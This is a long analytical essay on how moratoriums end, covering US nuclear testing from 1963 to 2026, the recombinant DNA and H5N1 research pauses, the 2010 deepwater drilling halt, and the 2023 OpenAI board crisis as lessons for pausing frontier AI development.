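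The Chiefs themselves said the treaty fell short. The Soviet Union probably led in very large weapons and would keep that lead, and it could use underground tests to catch up in small ones. But the Chiefs thought the treaty might widen the split between the Soviet Union and China, which would outweigh the technical losses. They worried most about "euphoria" in the West, which might make people less willing to pay for defence. So they asked for four safeguards, all of which the United States could adopt alone without breaking the treaty.

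| Safeguard | What it offered doubters | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests | Weapons development would go on | Tests continued until 1992 |
| Modern weapons laboratories and research programmes | Skilled scientists would stay | Congress gave the laboratories a new mission in 1993 |
| Facilities to restart atmospheric tests promptly | The country could answer a sudden Soviet restart like that of 1961 | President Gerald Ford cut this to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred all funds for it in 1993 |
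| Better monitoring of the Soviet Union and China | Cheating would be harder to hide | Monitoring continues |

Senators wanted an assurance that the government would carry out the safeguards, and Kennedy gave it on 10 September in a letter to Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service, in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), considers the letter instrumental in winning over Dirksen and, with him, the Senate. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. That was 14 more votes than it needed, so it might have passed with weaker safeguards, but probably less easily if the Chiefs had opposed it.

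The first safeguard disappointed those who had hoped the treaty would slow the arms race. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, about 680 of them after 1963. It averaged about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970, up from fewer than 20 a year between 1945 and 1962. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without these tests the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The 1963 treaty largely ended American and Soviet fallout, but it gave the Joint Chiefs roughly what they had wanted in the summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

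### The law of 1992

Underground tests stopped only when the Cold War was over. In October 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a moratorium. According to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, this made Americans ask why they still needed tests. On 4 June 1992 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt, which would end if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested.

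The Senate voted 55 to 40 for a different plan, by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. According to *Nuclear Testing Ban*, by the environmental group League of Conservation Voters, the plan would stop tests for nine months and then allow up to 15 over the next three and a quarter years. Congress put the limits into an annual spending act, *Public Law 102-377* (1992). President George H. W. Bush opposed the limits but could not veto them without vetoing the act's other spending, and he signed it on 2 October. Workers in Nevada had almost finished preparing a joint test with Britain, called Icecap, and the tower for it is still standing.

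Bill Clinton, who became president in January 1993, used none of the 15 tests. That July he extended the moratorium and said he would order preparations for tests if another country broke it. China tested in October, but Clinton still did not resume testing. He extended the moratorium again in 1994 and 1995, although China went on testing until 1996.

The act also banned underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". That wording stood in *50 U.S.C. § 2530* until Congress amended it in 2013. Under it, India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 lifted the ban, but the United States didn't resume testing.

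### Work for the laboratories

In 1993 Congress also set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons laboratories' skills and the reliability of existing weapons without nuclear explosions. Scientists test a weapon's non-nuclear parts separately and together. In "subcritical" experiments, they compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They then use computer models, checked against these experiments and the records of old tests, to predict how the whole weapon would behave.

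The programme gave the people most likely to demand tests other work and the money to do it. Congress also provided $211 million in the 1994 budget for the Nevada site and for maintaining the ability to resume underground tests there, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2531*.

Some in Congress wanted an exception for very small nuclear explosions. In 1995 a Senate defence bill authorised a programme of "hydronuclear" experiments, which produce a brief chain reaction. The Congressional Record shows that Exon and Hatfield tried to remove the programme from the bill. That August, Clinton instead backed a treaty that would allow no nuclear yield. He attached six safeguards, including the stewardship programme.

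By law, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war, must also assess the weapons every year and report whether tests would help resolve any problem. This makes it harder for a president to claim a technical need that the experts don't see. But if the experts did report such a need, the moratorium would probably be at serious risk.

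### Why the halt survived the Senate

In 1996 Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Joint Chiefs supported it with the safeguards, as they had supported the 1963 treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting "present". Opponents, mostly Republicans, doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests or catch other countries cheating. The safeguards could not include permission to keep testing underground, the concession that had helped most in 1963, and the stewardship programme was only six years old.

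The moratorium survived because it had never depended on the treaty. Ratification needed 67 votes, and in Putnam's terms the win-set for a binding agreement was too small, but a president could continue a voluntary halt without a vote. A senator could oppose a permanent ban without wanting a test the next year. Anyone who wanted tests now had to persuade a president to order them, and nobody did for 26 years. Trump's first administration declined to revive the treaty, but in 2018 it promised not to resume explosive tests unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026).

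### Trump's order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Three days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department would carry out any tests, said in an interview, "These are not nuclear explosions." He said the plan was to test the other parts of the weapons (Fortune, 2025).

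The State Department took the order more literally. In a speech on 6 February 2026, attached to *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, its under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He also said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoriums. China and Russia deny testing. The organisation that monitors the test ban recorded two very small seismic events that day, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. In an analysis, the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, notes that American officials may have other information.

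Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that monitors can't be relied on to catch secret nuclear tests. They say they can detect an explosion of 500 tons, but that assumes nobody is hiding it. A country can muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground chamber. If rivals test this way and the United States doesn't, they may learn things it can't. The Panofsky panel had the same concern in 1961.

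Hoover notes, however, that no American official has claimed a technical need for tests. The laboratories had certified the weapons only a few weeks before the order, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) expected other countries to respond to an American test with their own and use them to catch up. China has carried out only 45 tests, so it probably has more to learn from each new one.

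How much a country would learn from testing depends on the size of the explosions. Hoover cites a 2012 National Research Council report which found that tests of one to 100 tons could help all three countries modernise their arsenals and develop low-yield weapons. Developing new types of strategic weapons would probably require several tests of thousands of tons. Small secret tests may therefore have helped China somewhat, but an open return to large ones could help it much more.

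Evidence that the government will resume testing has since been mixed. On 11 February the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, told them to carry out the president's testing directive by the end of 2028 (Salem, 2026, *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity*). In April it requested $27.4 billion for weapons work, $7 billion more than the year before, but the request had no separate item for nuclear tests (Exchange Monitor, 2026, *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item*). In August Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was still arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

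As of 24 September, the United States had not carried out a nuclear test. Six days later, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). In October, the administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*), which could address the administration's suspicions without a test.

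The lack of a nuclear test in the first year is weak evidence of restraint. Kennedy had needed only ten days to test, but the Arms Control Association, in *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), estimated that preparing a contained underground explosion would take at least 36 months. If that is right, even a government determined to test could not have done so yet.

### What had changed since 1961

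Security hawks again argued, without public proof, that a rival was testing in secret, and that the United States would fall behind if it held back. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs and most of the atomic energy commissioners had wanted tests, but in 2025 the order came from the president, while the laboratories and Strategic Command reported no technical need. Wright, whose department oversees the laboratories, played down the order.

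In 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing first, which spared the United States most of the diplomatic damage of restarting its own tests. Russia and China now say they are observing their moratoriums, so an American test would look like the first breach among the major powers. North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 did not lead the United States to resume testing, but North Korea was a far weaker rival than the Soviet Union had been.

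The legal form of the test limits matters less than one might expect. The 1963 treaty still forbids atmospheric tests, but the moratorium on underground tests is a voluntary policy, as it was under Kennedy. The 1992 law had most of its effect early, when it stopped an active testing programme and required the president to justify any restart. After that, the laboratories built substitutes for testing, and the ability to test at short notice declined.

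Public opinion probably favours restraint more than it did in 1961, when most Americans polled wanted tests. *Nevadans Against Nuclear Weapons Testing*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes opposition from a chamber of commerce, advocates for veterans and a former adviser to the first President Bush, and calls testing unpopular in Nevada. NTI campaigns against testing, so its account is weaker evidence than a series of polls would be.

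### Was there anything left to gain?

A sceptic could say that the moratorium lasted because the United States gave up very little by keeping it. After 1,030 tests, American scientists had more data than anyone else, and a halt kept their rivals from catching up. The National Research Council found that hydronuclear tests would have limited value to the United States compared with its stewardship tools. On this view, the moratorium protected an American advantage and is weak evidence about whether a country would give up something it badly wanted.

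I think this is largely right about recent decades, but less so about the beginning. In 1992 the Bush administration still wanted tests, and Clinton gave up 15 that the law allowed, before anyone knew how well the substitutes would work. Tests are now worth little partly because the government spent 30 years and many billions of dollars replacing them. Low technical value also doesn't remove all the pressure to test, since Trump gave his order when no official was claiming a technical need.

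The objection limits the comparison with AI. Stockpile stewardship could replace most of what the military got from explosions, because the aim was to keep existing weapons working. A company that holds back a frontier model gives up abilities that its existing models lack and that customers may pay a great deal for.

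## Halts in genetic engineering, virus research and offshore drilling, 1974–2017

The nuclear laboratories could manage without test explosions because the government paid for other ways to learn what they needed. Molecular biologists had no such substitute in 1974, when some asked colleagues around the world to stop some of the most promising experiments in their field. Influenza researchers stopped some of their own work in 2012, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld funding from related research. When the government halted deepwater drilling after a disaster in 2010, by contrast, oil companies fought the order in court.

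### The biologists' letter

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually copied this "recombinant" DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague objected to it. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as plasmids,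 the small rings of DNA in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA.

They described the conditions for ending the halt twice. Their main recommendation was to wait until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or had adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. Their closing paragraph set an easier condition, requiring only that "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and that the outstanding questions had found "some resolution". They set no fixed term, but they called for an international meeting early in 1975, which in practice gave the halt a review date.

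The signatories were halting research of their own. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had just shown how to join plasmids and copy them in bacteria. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who later reviewed the episode for a federal bioethics commission, knew of no violation of the voluntary halt (Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*).

### "The pause is over"

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most of the pressure to resume came from the attendees themselves, who wanted to get back to work and feared that strangers from other specialities would restrict them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructed the debates from tapes and interviews. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that a working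 group had just proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months.

On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and workers' compensation, and warned that the government would want a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show they could settle the matter themselves. The next morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the full statement. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording.

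The scientists had barely met their conditions under the stricter wording of 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. They had made more progress on preventing spread. Biologists could breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and one group at the meeting designed a safer virus on paper, but most of these organisms did not exist yet. The looser wording, which required only attempts and some resolution, fits what happened much better.

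The scientists still restricted the work, assigning each kind of experiment to one of four levels of precaution, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and showers. They deferred some experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. These rules covered many experiments that the 1974 letter had not restricted. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be greatest at the beginning and to change as the risks became clearer.

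A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the Asilomar rules almost immediately as a temporary measure. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own, stricter guidelines. These required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

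It is therefore hard to say when the moratorium ended. President Gerald Ford's *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies* (1976) described the guidelines as an extension of the moratorium. In practice, the halt continued long after Asilomar for biologists whose planned experiments needed one of the few high-security laboratories.

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, thought the guidelines had come only just in time. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He issued the guidelines before completing a study of their environmental effects, though he knew critics could sue him for it.

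### Lobbying, money and the epidemic that never came

The main fight over recombinant DNA came after the research resumed. Residents of university towns wanted their own controls. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to stop some of their experiments while a panel of eight citizens studied the risks. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under rules that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the federal ones.

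Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created an 11-member national commission, six of them not biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Scientists lobbied hard against the bill. Some had been among the first to warn of the dangers, but new findings had since convinced them that the work was safe, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*.

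Unlike some others in this campaign, Harvard's lobbyists wanted Congress to pass a law that would override local rules. A congressional aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* called the House version "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

None of the bills reached a floor vote in either house. Fredrickson gives much of the credit to the scientists' appeals. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* puts more weight on divisions within Congress, where some members wanted heavy penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments. Both were probably necessary, since lobbyists can block a bill much more easily when its supporters can't agree on its contents.

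Commercial interests were also growing. Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, in 1976, less than two years after signing the letter. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (August 1977), Fornell offered to help lobby against Kennedy's commission. He preferred to leave oversight to the health department, where he expected the "proprietary aspects of our programs" to get proper treatment. In 1978, Fredrickson's staff met drug companies to discuss the companies' problems with a revision of the guidelines. But these companies cannot have done much to end the original halt, because the Asilomar vote came more than a year before Genentech was founded. Most firms also followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

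Competition between laboratories put more direct strain on the rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had copied this way. He used a new plasmid that the NIH's committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan thinks Ullrich, who was new to the country, misunderstood the rule at first. But Ullrich had known for almost a month that he lacked permission when he confirmed his success on 2 March. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe. In July the NIH certified the plasmid he had first used.

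The NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments and reduced precautions for others |
| January 1980 | Eased the rules for some work with K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

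David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. The NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 for a mandatory version instead.

No epidemic had come from a recombinant DNA laboratory, which helped the people who wanted looser rules. On its own this was weak evidence, because the laboratories had been working under strict precautions. Specialists in infection had better evidence, and at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 they concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. Two British scientists had presented similar results at Asilomar, but the participants had too little time to absorb them. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines had not consulted more experts on infection.

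### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In December the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that others could use to repeat the work (Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012)).

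On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on any research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They also stopped experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). They said they wanted to give governments and organisations time to discuss the work, as CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported. They did not make resuming depend on the outcome of those discussions, so they could have restarted in late March without breaking any promise.

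They extended the pause instead, while national authorities reviewed safety and security. By October the leading researchers wanted to resume work. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, pointed out that the Dutch government's advisers still considered the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory adequate. Canada's public health agency had decided that such viruses needed the highest level of containment, one level above that of Fouchier's laboratory. The three researchers argued that the studies were essential for preparing for a pandemic, and that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should resume them.

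The wider group declared an end to the pause in January 2013, in Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues' *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They judged that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The October article had described the conditions in nearly identical words, so the official reviews had apparently made little difference in those three months, but many more researchers now agreed to restart.

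Even so, the end of the pause was fairly orderly. The signatories told scientists in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting, and told those elsewhere to hold off on American-funded work. A month later, the US government published its conditions for funding such experiments. But the people who wanted to resume had also decided when the conditions for ending the pause were met, and nobody outside the profession had to agree.

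### Stopping the money

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for new research that could make certain viruses more dangerous. A few months earlier, workers at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and others had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause covered "gain-of-function" projects expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. The White House asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The funding pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a new policy.

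Pressure for exceptions began almost immediately. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, was trying to adapt MERS to mice, which it does not readily infect, so that researchers could test treatments on them. This was a fairly routine step in drug research, but an order aimed at work that makes viruses more dangerous also covered it. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH eventually let ten continue, five on MERS and five on influenza.

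The exemptions probably helped the pause last, because they gave scientists with the strongest medical arguments less reason to attack the whole policy. The other projects stayed on hold while a contractor assessed the risks and benefits and the government's biosecurity board made its recommendations. On 19 December 2017, more than three years after the pause began, the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments before it funded them. This met the government's condition for ending the pause, and the NIH lifted it the same day.

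American policy has since tightened again. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy. The government missed its 120-day deadline for writing that policy.

### The drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. On 27 May President Barack Obama announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The Interior Department, which regulates offshore oil, applied it to wells in more than 500 feet of water, and work stopped at 33 of them. Companies could keep pumping oil from wells already in production.

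A deepwater rig could cost its user about $500,000 a day, whether or not it was drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined the suit. On 22 June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, issued an injunction against the moratorium. He found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained why one accident meant that every deepwater rig was an imminent danger. The department had also wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the six-month halt, and several of them had objected in public.

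Feldman's injunction led to very little drilling, because few companies wanted to restart an expensive well when the government had already promised a new order. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, and on 12 July the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, issued a second moratorium. It stopped mostly the same rigs but defined them by their equipment instead of water depth, and Salazar justified it much more fully. It would expire on 30 November, or earlier if he was satisfied about drilling safety and the industry's ability to contain a blown-out well and clean up a spill.

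Louisiana's politicians kept pressing for drilling to resume, mainly by citing forecasts of lost jobs. The state's Republican governor, Bobby Jindal, used estimates from its development agency. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, made his own estimates for a group that supported the industry. The Interior Department also expected heavy job losses, but in September a group of federal agencies published a lower range of estimates.

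| Estimate | Expected job losses |
| --- | --- |
| Louisiana, June 2010 | More than 10,000 in the state within a few months, and possibly 20,000 in 12 to 18 months |
| Interior Department, July 2010 | About 23,000 |
| Mason, July 2010 | About 8,000 in the Gulf states and 12,000 nationally |
| Federal agencies, September 2010 | 8,000 to 12,000 at the peak, all temporary |

The measured losses were much smaller. The federal agencies found that only about 2,000 rig workers had left their jobs by September, partly because companies kept skilled crews on for repairs and maintenance. In 2014 Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard, compared employment along the coast with employment further inland, before and after the spill, and found that employment and wages had risen in the Louisiana parishes that depended most on oil.

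The moratorium may still have caused job losses. BP was spending billions of dollars on the clean-up at the time, much of it in the same places, and Aldy could measure only the combined effect. But the forecasters had mostly assumed that companies would dismiss workers when rigs went idle, which was often wrong for a halt of known length.

Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, had a stronger means of pressure than the forecasts. In late September she blocked the Senate's vote on Jacob Lew, Obama's choice for budget director, and said she would keep blocking it until the government lifted or substantially eased the moratorium. Salazar lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early and three weeks before the midterm elections.

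The timing makes political pressure a plausible cause, but there are other explanations. Engineers had sealed the well on 19 September, and the Interior Department had issued new drilling safety rules on 30 September. Its head of offshore regulation, Michael Bromwich, had also delivered his report on the three safety questions a month early, perhaps because of the election. If Salazar was trying to satisfy Landrieu, he failed, because she kept blocking Lew until 18 November, complaining that companies still couldn't get permits.

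She was right about the permits. The department did not approve a well of the kind it had halted until 28 February 2011, after the industry had assembled equipment to contain a blowout. Salazar had officially ended the moratorium before companies met his containment condition, but his officials enforced that condition through the permits for several more months, so the official end changed very little for anyone with an idle rig.

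### Who bore the cost, and who wrote the new rules

The biologists and flu researchers could organise their own halts because relatively few people knew how to do the work, and most of them knew one another. A researcher who ignored a halt would have needed colleagues to publish and fund the results. Waiting delayed their work and perhaps lost them credit for a discovery, but they kept their salaries. But oil companies had lenders, shareholders and rental contracts, and their suppliers lost income without having any say. A company that has committed to years of payments for computing power is more like the oil companies, even if its scientists feel about the risks as Berg did.

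The voluntary halts started quickly and covered many countries, but they depended on people who were competing with one another. Fredrickson saw the Asilomar agreements weaken within about a year. A funding ban is easier to enforce, since an agency only has to stop paying, but it doesn't restrict anyone with another source of money. That limitation mattered little in virology, where governments paid for most of the work, but it would be serious in an industry that raises its own capital.

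Officials or scientists had at least some replacement rules ready when they ended each of these halts. This made the halts easier to keep, because people who wanted to resume could work on the rules instead of attacking the delay. It also made the quality of the rules important, as well as who judged them ready. The Asilomar scientists and the flu researchers judged this for themselves. Berg and his colleagues had set such loose conditions that hardly anyone could accuse them of breaking their word. They used this freedom to replace a narrow halt with broader rules that let most of the work go ahead under precautions.

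## AI company boards and written pledges under pressure, 2023 to early 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and the letter replied, "That point is now." The pause required companies to agree, and no leading laboratory stopped. In 1974, by contrast, biologists had asked colleagues to put off experiments that they wanted to do themselves. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

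Nobody paused, so the letter offers little evidence about how a pause ends. A company that wanted to hold back would need either someone with the authority to overrule its managers or rules that the managers had to follow. OpenAI's board had that authority, and Anthropic wrote such rules. By early 2026, employees had forced OpenAI's board to reverse its most important decision, and Anthropic had withdrawn its main promise to stop.

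### A board that investors could not outvote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the non-profit's board.

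Under the terms OpenAI (2019) described, investors and employees could earn a limited return, at most 100 times the investment for the first investors, and the non-profit would own anything above that. They all signed an agreement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and only directors without one could vote when the mission might conflict with investors' interests.

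Investors therefore had no vote on a halt. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he left too.

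Over the weekend OpenAI's senior managers urged the directors to resign. In the staff letter quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, employees alleged that the directors replied that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That answer would have fitted the 2019 agreements, but it was unlikely to reassure employees. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

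Murati tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Monday, Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new subsidiary. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI employees wrote to the board that they might join the two men at Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both. They said Microsoft had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee. More than 500 had signed when InformationWeek published *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed and venture capital investors had come to support them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had helped make the decision the letter opposed,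 also signed.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, whom the employees had suggested as a director, became chairman.

### Not a decision to slow AI

The dismissal was not a decision to slow AI. The directors announced no halt to any training or release, and they chose a replacement who already ran research and products.

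A committee of the new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published, they found that the previous board had removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances. They concluded that the previous board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

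The new board had an interest in that conclusion, so the summary alone would deserve some caution, but the former directors gave much the same account when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported both statements and Altman's denial that he was dishonest.

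Safety was still part of the background. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Directors who can't rely on their chief executive's information would struggle to judge when to stop a dangerous project. They may therefore have been trying to protect their ability to stop one later, though they had not yet blocked anything.

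### Why almost everyone signed

Employees had several reasons to sign, one of which was money. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The sale was back on after he returned, and investors were ready to buy up to $1 billion of stock and conceivably more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

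$1 billion split evenly among 770 employees comes to about $1.3 million each. The actual amounts must have varied widely, and other shareholders could sell too, but many signatories probably had a large sum at stake. Gulf News reported that the sale went through the following year at the same valuation.

Money doesn't fully explain the threat to leave. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would probably have lost much of their value, so the threat protected the shares only if the board gave in. The threat was also easy to make, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

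Loyalty to Altman probably motivated many people, but not the most senior ones. Murati had worked for his return, yet in 2026 she testified that he had told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

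The employees gave distrust of the board as their reason. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations. Shear made the same complaint when he had been in the job for two days at most, which suggests that it was not only a cover for the employees' financial interests. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

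Fear for the company's survival was probably the main reason employees signed, since it moved even people who distrusted Altman. They feared losing their shares and salaries, but also their colleagues and unfinished work. The directors had given them no specific reason to accept such a loss. The last few dozen signatures are weak evidence of private opinion, because by then not signing took some courage.

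In Putnam's terms, the directors needed ratification from people who had no formal vote. The 2019 agreements ranked the mission above everyone's shares, but they could not make anyone stay at OpenAI. Microsoft, which also had no seat on the board, applied pressure by offering the staff jobs.

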